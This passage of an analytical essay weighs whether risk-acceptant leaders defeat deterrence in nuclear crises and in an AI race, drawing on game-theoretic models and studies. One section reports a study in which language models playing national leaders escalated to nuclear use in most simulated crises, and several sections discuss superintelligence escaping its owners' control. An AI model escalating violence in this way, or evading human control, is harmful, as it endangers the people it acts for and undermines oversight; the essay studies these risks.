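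Mao was cautious again in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border and Soviet officials had hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites. China agreed to negotiate, and that October its leaders dispersed from the capital because they feared a surprise attack. They would have had less reason to do either if they had truly thought nuclear war was survivable and even useful.

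China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, so Mao had good reason to sound unafraid of them. He had been calling the atom bomb a paper tiger since 1946 to signal that nobody could blackmail China with it. But he also took risks. He sent troops to fight the Americans in Korea in 1950, and in 1958 he started a crisis with a nuclear power knowing that it might escalate. His record suggests that he would accept a moderate risk and then work to keep it moderate. It can't show what he would have done if the danger had kept rising and the only way out had been humiliating.

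### Counting crises

Case studies of famous leaders can mislead, so political scientists have also compared outcomes across many crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig assembled 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, each recording how one state fared against one opponent. He found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to achieve its goals, even after accounting for conventional military strength.

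Kroenig's explanation is that in brinkmanship, a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, so it should accept a greater risk of one, like a state with missile defences in Powell's model. If Kroenig is right, a leader can become harder to frighten just because his country has built more warheads.

Sechser and Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They examined more than two hundred threats in which one state tried to force another to change its behaviour, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than other states. They call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz). They think the weapons help to deter attacks on their owners, but that hardly anyone believes a threat to use them for conquest, because carrying it out would do the owner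 so much political and military harm.

Kroenig and Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Kroenig asks whether a state achieved its basic aims in a crisis, and a state that only wanted to keep what it had can do that without compelling anyone. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether the target of a compellent threat complied. Nuclear weapons could help with the first and not the second, which is roughly what one would expect from Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence. Their cases also differ, since Kroenig looks only at crises in which both states had nuclear weapons.

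Kroenig's 52 observations also contain less information than 52 independent cases would. Each side of a confrontation appears separately, and one crisis can contribute several pairs of states, so a handful of big Cold War episodes can account for much of the pattern. He tries to correct for states selecting themselves into crises, but this is very hard. In Powell's auction, a state that knows it is less resolute never enters the crisis, so the most effective threats may never produce a crisis to count.

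Neither dataset measures how much risk a leader would accept. Kroenig infers resolve from the size of the arsenals, and Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states with and without nuclear weapons. A secure leader and a desperate one count the same in both datasets if their countries have the same number of warheads. These studies therefore offer some evidence on whether nuclear danger gives states leverage in general, but almost none on whether it gives them less leverage over a leader who welcomes risk.

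### Which crises run on chance?

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald proposed in 2019 that such studies conflict because they mix several kinds of crisis. They sort nuclear crises into four kinds based on two features. One is whether either side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and its leaders know it. The other is whether leaders can control escalation, which depends on things like firm command over the weapons, clear red lines, good communication, and keeping conventional forces away from nuclear ones.

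| Name | Reason to use nuclear weapons first? | Can leaders control escalation? | What mostly decides the outcome | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Little | Yes | Conventional forces | China and India at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Yes | Conventional and nuclear forces, depending on how far the crisis climbs | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Little | No | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
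| Firestorm | Strong | No | Nuclear forces | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

On this view, Schelling's method belongs mainly in the third row. In a stability-instability crisis, there is little risk of uncontrolled escalation, so nuclear threats have little effect and a leader can be aggressive without being especially bold. In a staircase crisis, leaders escalate by deliberate choice rather than by chance. A firestorm crisis is very dangerous, but events may move too fast for either side to use the danger as a signal.

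This would help to explain the statistical dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shared danger raises a threat's chance of success by 30 percentage points in brinkmanship crises and has no effect in others. If one crisis in four involves brinkmanship, the average effect is only 7.5 points, which is too small to detect reliably in a few dozen cases.

Bell and Macdonald expect leaders to enter the most dangerous crises only over vital interests, but to enter stability-instability crises even over minor ones. If so, leaders in the most dangerous crises will have high critical risks because of what they have at stake, whatever their temperaments.

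The framework sorts cases, and three past crises and one hypothetical one can't test it. Some of the sorting is debatable. The United States had a huge nuclear advantage in 1962, so whether the Cuban crisis belongs under brinkmanship or firestorm depends on how attractive a first strike looked to Kennedy. Calling a crisis uncontrollable is also easier sixty years later, when we know from the archives about the stray aircraft and the nuclear torpedo.

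### Does it help to seem mad?

Nixon's bomber flights didn't sway Hanoi, but one failure is weak evidence about whether a reputation for madness generally makes threats more believable. Roseanne McManus argues in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) that the effect depends on the kind of madness. A leader may calculate sensibly but have extreme goals, or he may not weigh consequences properly at all, and either may be true of a single issue or of everything. She thinks it is most useful to seem extreme about one issue and sensible otherwise, and she illustrates the argument with Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi.

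In her argument, every threat comes with a promise to stop if the demand is met. If a leader seems extreme only about one province, others can believe both that he will fight for it and that he will stop once he has it. If he seems extreme about everything, others find his threats more believable but have no reason to give him the province, because they can't trust him to stop there.

In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus tested the idea on a larger scale, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. These leaders did worse at deterring challenges in general. In crises, they sometimes did worse too, but the reputation helped under some conditions. Joshua Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) used five survey experiments and found that a leader who seems mad gains limited advantages over foreign adversaries but loses support at home.

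These studies suggest that the advantage is real but small and easily cancelled. They also measure a leader's reputation, which doesn't show why he accepts danger. Press reports are an especially poor guide to leaders the press already dislikes, and a government may threaten those leaders for reasons unrelated to their sanity.

### Threats that run on a machine

Experiments can at least vary one thing at a time. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat works better if the leader hands the decision to a computer, which has no fear of death to stop it from retaliating. The Soviet Union had already built a partly automated system, often called Dead Hand, that could pass launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership.

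Everyone in the experiments read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British citizens. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also lowered support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent. When a machine rather than Putin controlled the decision, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 points higher and the chance of accidental nuclear use 13 points higher. Strong opposition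 to crossing the line was also higher, at 20 percent compared with 11 percent.

The explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made people see Russia as more threatening, want more defence spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Automation didn't significantly increase any of these effects.

The first study included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In February 2024, a second study of about 1,060 people left that sentence out. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to give way was no longer statistically significant.

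The third study, in October 2024, questioned 117 members of the British Parliament. On average, they put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line at 34 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the explicit threat, and 39 percent when a machine would carry out that threat. Automation hardly changed how believable they found the threat, and they didn't think it made accidents significantly more likely. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

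Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for this puzzle. The members may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could blame a machine. The second explanation resembles Schelling's remark that people find it easier to back away from an impersonal danger than from an opponent.

These results bear on risk-takers only indirectly. Most of the automated threat isn't left to chance, since the machine is supposed to launch whenever NATO crosses the line. It works more like the trip wire than the die. Only the fear of an accidental launch belongs to Schelling's method, and that fear appeared among the public but not among the politicians. The researchers also tested whether traits such as hawkishness changed people's reactions, and found no consistent pattern.

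The politicians seemed ready to accept a great deal of danger. Facing an explicit threat from Putin, they put the chance of a nuclear attack at more than one in three, yet their average answer still leaned toward defending Estonia. Read literally, that implies a very high critical risk for ordinary legislators. More likely, people answering a questionnaire don't feel the danger they have just written down. Mao's speech calls for the same caution, because neither he nor the politicians had to act on what they said that day.

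Games with an active opponent come a little closer to a crisis. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. Some teams had a secret way to hack the other side's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many of those teams used it, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of them launched a nuclear attack. The players had relevant experience but faced no real consequences, so the figures can't be taken as the odds that a real cabinet would do the same.

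### Groups that gamble with their own money

Economists and biologists have studied shared disaster in experiments with small but real losses. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each of them 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the group collected 120 euros, the students kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all faced a known chance of losing all of it. Milinski designed the game to model dangerous climate change, but its players face a shared risk.

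When the chance of loss was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 percent one group did, and at 10 percent none did. This is close to what the critical-risk formula suggests. A student who pays his fair share, the equivalent of giving way, ends up with 20 euros for certain. If nobody pays, he either keeps 40 euros, the equivalent of winning, or loses everything. His critical risk is therefore 50 percent, so the students who faced a 10 percent risk were right to gamble.

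At 90 percent, half the groups missed the target, even though paying was worth 20 euros to each student and not paying was worth only 4 on average if the group missed it. The students didn't need to love risk for this to happen, though an observer who saw only the result might have called them reckless. Each had a reason to hope that the others would pay, and perhaps to stop paying once it looked as if they wouldn't.

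Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) ran a related game in which most groups avoided disaster when players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. When players knew only that the amount lay within a range, the groups nearly always failed. This seems to contradict Schelling, who thought a cliff was frightening because nobody could locate its edge. The difference probably lies in how much each person can reduce the danger. When the threshold is known, everyone knows that one player who holds back can doom the group, but when it is uncertain, each contribution makes only a small difference, so it is easier to rely on others. Either of Schelling's climbers, by contrast, can reduce the danger considerably by stepping back.

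These players had no opponent to intimidate and could lose no more than the money they had just received. Paying into the fund helped everyone equally, whereas a leader who backs down in a crisis benefits a rival. The games show that groups of ordinary people can fail to prevent a disaster they all want to avoid, but not how far one determined leader would go.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

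A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can play a national leader hundreds of times without the expense of assembling generals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves.

Each side led a fictional superpower modelled loosely on those of the Cold War. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not, and secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also gave each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more violent, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games.

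Threats seldom worked. Payne could trace what followed 268 nuclear-level actions. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of them, and after only 18 percent of those that involved using at least tactical nuclear weapons. At least one side used such weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

Deadlines mattered a great deal. In open-ended games against other models, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time. When the scenario set a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games and crossed the nuclear threshold in every one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lesser strikes to that level.

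These results are weaker evidence that shared risk doesn't deter than they seem, because the rules of the game gave the models little reason to avoid it. The side that took the more violent action usually gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A player about to lose therefore had almost nothing further to lose, like Ellsberg's two-valued officials, to whom disaster is no worse than defeat. Its reason to gamble was strongest just before the deadline.

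Some of the boldness also came from the instructions. One of the two leaders had a written profile that described his risk tolerance as high, and the other side received an intelligence report that described it as "Dangerously high". Payne answers that the models behaved very differently from each other even though they received the same profiles. That is a fair reply to the claim that the instructions explain everything, but it doesn't show how bold the models would have been without those instructions.

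Payne acknowledges that his study used few games and that newer models quickly replace old ones. He suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that the long record of nuclear restraint may owe more to luck than people think. His game can't show which explanation is right. He also cites an earlier war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than American national security experts facing the same crisis with China. The models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between the people they were dealing with, so they are poor substitutes for a particular leader whose reasons for accepting danger are uncertain.

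## Does the shared danger of losing control of AI deter anyone from racing?

When Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, the danger of nuclear war fell for everyone, himself included. A threat that leaves something to chance works because the adversary can make itself safer by giving way. But a government that drops out of a race for advanced AI may not become safer, because its rival could carry on and build a system that escapes control and harms everyone.

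Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count loss of control as the third danger of an AI race, after being overtaken by a rival and starting a war, and as the only new one. In one way it works well as the kind of threat Schelling described, because nobody has to decide to carry it out. But the risk from his black box ended when the Russians complied, whereas the risk of losing control of AI ends only if both sides stop racing.

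That changes how much danger a leader will accept. Take the comfortable leader, with his values of 100, 0 and −900. Suppose that if he stays out of the race, his rival still builds the system with probability q, at the same risk of disaster. His critical risk becomes

r* = (W − S)/(W − D − q(S − D))

His critical risk rises from 10 to 18 percent if q is 50 percent, and to 53 percent if q is 90 percent. If he is certain that the rival will go ahead, it rises to 100 percent, so he will race at any risk short of certain disaster, even though he fears disaster as much as before.

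### Why the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, revised 2026), a finance paper, works out the extreme case. Finance theory usually treats uncertainty as a reason to delay an irreversible investment. If a hastier competitor fails, it normally loses only its own money, but in an AI race its failure may also ruin the firm that waited.

In his model, two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks people can. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that costs each state D. (S no longer means the value of giving way, and D is now the size of a loss, written as a positive number.)

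Leader's payoff: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D. A state deploys when it would rather lead than follow, so the term drops out of the comparison. The state deploys once V reaches

I/((1 − 2S)π)

This threshold doesn't depend on D, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to delay deployment. The size of the disaster does matter to whether deployment is worth it compared with nobody deploying at all. For the leader to break even, V must reach

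(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the follower gets nothing, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A state will deploy once the prize reaches 1.25. If disaster would cost it 100, it breaks even only when the prize reaches about 26, and if disaster would cost 1,000, only at about 251. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It gets wider as the disaster gets worse, because the break-even point rises while the deployment point stays where it is. (His paper subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when it defines the width, but his reasoning is clear.)

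For example, if the prize is 10 and each country would lose 100 in a disaster, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20. Both would be at 0 if neither deployed, but each deploys because it would rather lose 13 than 20. Even the break-even prize is too low for the two countries together, because a leader that counts only its own losses ignores the other country's 100. Tan finds that when both countries' losses are counted, deployment should wait until the prize reaches about 51.

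He contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where a state that waits survives. Disaster therefore enters only the payoff from attacking and does not cancel out of the comparison. With the same numbers, and with π as the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, a state would not attack for a prize below 26, or below 251 if its loss from retaliation were 1,000.

The players in this model are risk-neutral, so they weigh a disaster in proportion to its size. A taste for risk would hardly change what they do. When the rival is about to deploy anyway, going first wins the prize if the AI is safe and leaves them only slightly worse off if it isn't. A cautious leader and a reckless one would therefore both race, and an outside observer would probably call both reckless.

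Tan thinks his result explains why the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. The result is consistent with what happened, but two governments that didn't believe the warnings would also have sped up. The model also can't be used to predict when anyone will deploy, because although Tan describes a race over time, his thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment.

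### A rival who might wait

The shared danger cancels out in Tan's equations because if one state holds back, its rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that once a race is under way, the opponent accelerates by default and can no longer be deterred. But if the rival might also hold back, waiting offers some safety.

Suppose that the rival deploys only with probability q when you wait, and that the follower still gets nothing. Waiting then costs you q(1 − π)D on average, where deploying exposes you to the whole of (1 − π)D. You deploy once the prize reaches

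(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π

If disaster costs 100, the threshold is 1.25 when the rival is certain to go ahead (q = 1), as in the original case, and 26.25 when the rival is certain to hold back (q = 0), as in the nuclear case. With an even chance of either, it is 13.75. So the cost of disaster cancels out completely only when the rival is certain to go ahead. If disaster costs 1,000, even a one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25.

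This is where differences between leaders start to matter. The table gives the smallest prize for which three leaders would deploy, with an 80 percent chance of safe AI and a disaster that costs 100. One of them counts the disaster in full, and another counts only a tenth of it, perhaps because he has a bunker or doesn't believe the experts. The remaining leader counts it in full but would also lose 25 if the rival got safe AI first. (Tan's equations leave a follower who gets no share at 0, no worse off than if nobody had deployed, although he writes of lost sovereignty.)

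| Chance that the rival deploys if he waits | Counts the whole disaster | Counts a tenth of it | Also dreads coming second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.25 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 10% | 23.75 | 3.50 | 21.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 1.50 | Deploys for no prize |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | Deploys for no prize |

The leader who dreads coming second is the most dangerous of the three when he expects his rival to race, but he is as patient as any of them when he expects his rival to wait. The leader who counts only a tenth of the disaster's harm, by contrast, would deploy for a prize of 4 even if he were sure his rival never would.

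If the prize is worth 10, a leader who counts the whole disaster deploys only if he thinks the rival is more than 65 percent likely to deploy. If both leaders reason this way, they could both race or both wait, and either outcome would confirm what they had expected of each other. The suicide region then contains a peaceful outcome as well as a suicidal one.

The shared danger also doesn't cancel out when a rival is certain to deploy, but not yet. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer the longer people research safety before deploying it, with diminishing returns. Suppose each year of research halves the remaining chance of disaster, so that it is 25 percent after two years and 12.5 percent after three. After two years, a state that expects its rival to deploy immediately will deploy first for a prize as small as 1.33. If it expects the rival to take another year, waiting halves the danger, so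 it will deploy first only for a prize of at least 18. The race is most intense when the two sides are level and each thinks the other is about to deploy.

In all these cases, a leader's choice depends on how much his own deployment adds to the chance of disaster. If it adds x, he deploys once the prize reaches (I + xD)/π. If x is zero, he has no reason to care how bad the disaster would be. This also bears on "warning shots", smaller AI accidents that some people expect to frighten governments into cooperating. Tan predicts that they will make little difference unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, because they only raise estimates of D. That follows if x is zero. But if each side thinks the other might wait, an accident makes waiting more attractive to both, and each may expect it to have that effect on the other.

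### The leader who thinks he is safer

A leader may also believe that disaster is less likely if he deploys AI before his rival does. Tan gives the two states different chances of producing safe AI and finds that the leader gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) by going first, which he calls the saviour premium. The premium grows with the severity of the disaster, so the people who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

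Even a small perceived safety advantage can be enough to make a leader race. If disaster means a loss of 100 and the other numbers are as before, a leader who thinks his own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and his rival's 79 percent would go first even with no prize. If the loss is 1,000, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Each leader can believe his own AI is safer, though they can't both be right. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having defended competing at the frontier by arguing that others there would be less safe.

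This argument too relies on the rival being very likely to go ahead. Suppose a leader thinks his own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and his rival's has a 70 percent chance. Going first reduces the danger only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to deploy otherwise. If he thinks the rival is 50 percent likely to deploy, going first adds five percentage points to the risk of disaster, and his fear should make him wait. So to justify going first, he has to be fairly sure about the rival's plans as well as the rival's safety standards.

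The saviour premium is smaller for a leader who cares less about disaster. If he gives disaster only a tenth of its full weight, his premium is a tenth as large, and he races for the prize instead.

### Models in which both sides can hold back

People who favour racing often argue that if their side doesn't build advanced AI, a rival will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, quotes one of them, who thinks the AI race has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction: "They win and you lose." The essay points out that this treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

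Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing against each other is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. (Their table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but their prose makes the order clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 89 percent likely to race.

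Katzke and Futerman value a solitary race so low because they think the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would let its owner defeat any other state, including nuclear powers. But a system that could do that could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. The system would also have to improve very suddenly, before rivals could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Racing also draws money and people away from that work. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack to stop the project, and that the few people who control the system might overthrow democracy at home. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

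They also show how a state that puts its own survival first can still choose to risk everyone's. Suppose Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it should build, because building cuts the chance of the worst outcome from 20 percent to 10. If China's system had the same 10 percent chance of escaping control, building would make sense only if American leaders considered Chinese dominance at least 44 percent as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton made the opposite judgment about the first atomic test, which scientists had feared might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

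Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find the condition that separates the two games. They assume that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets a smaller amount, B. Each country either proceeds at a baseline pace or accelerates by paying less attention to safety. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either of them accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. Restraint is stable only if

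(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is the increase in a country's expected prize when it accelerates and its rival doesn't. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a slower country has a 25 percent chance of winning, that increase is 20. With a shared cost of 30, a country gets 60 if both hold back and 50 if it accelerates alone, so neither wants to break the truce. With a shared cost of only 10, accelerating alone is worth 70, and the truce collapses.

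Here too, c cancels out, as it does for Tan. A country whose rival is accelerating bears c whatever it does, so it accelerates too, however large c is. The shared danger can sustain a truce but can't end a race that has already started. Tan explains the disagreement in much the same way, saying that the RAND game covers the period before a race begins and his own covers the race itself.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and let each threaten to accelerate for good if the other ever does. This is the closest the AI race comes to a threat that leaves something to chance, because the punishment is a risk both countries share. The threat is also believable, because once one country has accelerated, the other wants to accelerate anyway.

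Suppose accelerating doesn't change what the countries earn before AGI arrives. The truce then holds if c is greater than the 20 points in the example times the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. If that chance is 10 percent, c only has to exceed 2, because a country that cheats gets just one round's advantage before its rival responds. If the chance is 50 percent, c has to exceed 10. The threat is therefore weaker when AGI seems near than when it seems far off, since a country that cheats may win before the punishment starts. The model keeps the chance the same in every round, so it doesn't show how a truce would change as AGI approached. The threat also works only if each side notices when the other cheats.

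Another RAND author, Root (2026), reaches a similarly guarded conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. When he adds risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation, he finds they could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that a ban on developing superintelligence could serve each state's own interests. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. When the two states are level and the loser gets nothing, their formulas give two important values of C, 1.6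 and 8.9, assuming that neither a head start nor luck counts for too much.

These values can be converted into critical risks, because a leader who values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −C has a critical risk of 1/(1 + C).

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | Critical risk | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Above 39% | Races whatever the rival does |
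| 1.6 to 8.9 | 10% to 39% | Does what he expects the rival to do |
| Above 8.9 | Below 10% | Pauses even if the rival races |

The last row contradicts Tan, whose states never hold back when the rival is certain to go ahead. The results differ because a state that pauses in this model can still win, 18 percent of the time if the rival is racing, and when it wins there is no catastrophe. Its pause therefore lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15 to about 12 percent. A leader who fears catastrophe enough will give up most of his chance of winning for that reduction. Such a pause seems closer to developing AI slowly and carefully than to a ban. Under a real ban, a state that stopped alone would have no chance of winning and could not make the rival's AI any safer.

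Changing the assumptions moves the boundaries a good deal. They fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, and to 0.8 and 2.2 if luck counts for twice as much. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, and both put the cost of catastrophe at 2. The leading state will pause even if the other races, because it still expects to win 62 percent of the time. The trailing state will race even if the other pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. A lead could therefore make one government more careful and the other less careful, even if they fear catastrophe equally.

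Roussel and colleagues arrived at the 15 percent by judgment, based on surveys of AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a one-in-ten chance. They admit that the surveys involve great uncertainty.

### One bold leader is enough

In these models, a truce lasts only if each leader prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. A risk-acceptant leader may prefer to race alone. In the RAND example, suppose one leader puts the shared cost at 30 and the other, who worries about catastrophe only a tenth as much, puts it at 3. The bold leader gets 77 by accelerating alone and 60 from a truce, so he accelerates. The cautious leader then gets 10 if he holds back and 30 if he accelerates, so he accelerates too. Both race because one of them worries less about the danger. Abraham and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two countries see the benefits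 and risks alike, an assumption they would like to relax.

Even the bold leader would prefer a truce, worth 60 to him, to a race, worth 57. So the threat to accelerate permanently could still deter him, but only while the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 15 percent. The cautious leader would keep to the truce whatever that chance was.

Katzke and Futerman rely on a stronger assumption, that states want to survive and feel safe but have no wish to expand. A leader who wants AI dominance for its own sake might value racing alone at 11 instead of 2. That is more than he values mutual restraint, so he would race even if he trusted his rival completely. He may also see some of the harms they list as benefits. They fear that control of superintelligence would give a handful of people unchecked power at home, but he would expect to be one of those people.

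A leader's reason for accepting danger therefore matters more in an AI race than in a nuclear crisis. A leader who races because he fears a rival's victory might stop if he believed the rival would stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, even that belief might not stop him, because somebody still wins after a mutual pause and he could lose. A leader who thinks losing control of AI wouldn't be so bad, or that his own engineers can prevent it, will race whatever the rival does.

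Seeming reckless can win concessions in a nuclear crisis, but it is much less useful in an AI race because the side that concedes is no safer if its rival keeps racing. A cautious leader who becomes convinced that his rival will never stop no longer has a reason to wait, so he races too unless he can stop the rival in some other way, such as sabotage.

The cautious side can also make this mistake on its own. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise Washington to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, American leaders who treat a Chinese sprint as certain are making an unjustified assumption, and it is the only one under which fear of catastrophe gives them no reason to slow down. Acting on it would give Beijing grounds to assume the same about the United States.

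## Is there evidence that leaders would accept catastrophe to win at AI?

No head of government or of a leading AI company seems to have said publicly that he would rather risk catastrophe than lose the AI race. Strategists' fear of such a leader rests mostly on analogy. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might likewise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. The three may be right, but they are forecasting how officials could reason and don't name any who reason this way.

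Leaders have said and done things that look reckless to people who take the danger seriously, but this doesn't show that they would accept catastrophe to win. A leader may race because he doesn't believe the warnings, or because he thinks a rival would handle the technology worse. Good evidence might change the first leader's mind, and the second may slow down if he can check what his rivals are doing. Neither measure would do much to restrain a leader who believes in the danger and would risk catastrophe just to come first.

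### What Trump says about the danger

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea within two days. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins". He then wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which he said the United States already has. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that on 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a conference. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world.

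Trump appears to value winning enormously and to see almost no chance of disaster. His remarks therefore reveal very little about his critical risk, since someone with that belief would race whether his limit was 1 percent or 90 percent. He also sounded confident that he could control the companies, saying the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them.

He came closer to showing how he sees defeat in an earlier speech, at the launch of his AI plan in July 2025. He said that America would let no foreign nation beat it and that "our children will not live in a planet controlled by the algorithms" of an adversary. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025) reports the speech and quotes a government website that describes a race for "global dominance". If he meant this literally, he would resemble the cornered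 leader, who sees giving way as subjugation, and he might keep racing even if evidence changed his mind about the danger. But he was promoting a policy, so the speech is weak evidence of what he would do in a crisis.

His allies give different reasons. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that emergency regulation would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. In the remarks that WYSO reports, he didn't weigh either racing or losing the race against losing control of AI. David Sacks, who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, wrote that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories. He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to slow down, but they should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. That would be a strange position for someone determined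 to win whatever the consequences, since it lets the leading American firms judge the danger themselves and stop whenever they like.

Rendall and colleagues think the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. They note that in early 2025 its cost-cutting office tried to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of those working on AI. The office wasn't singling out AI safety, though, so this looks more like neglect than a deliberate gamble. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls and, under certain conditions, allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which are powerful enough to train advanced AI. A government that put winning above everything else would be unlikely to help its rival in this way.

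### The accord and the hotline

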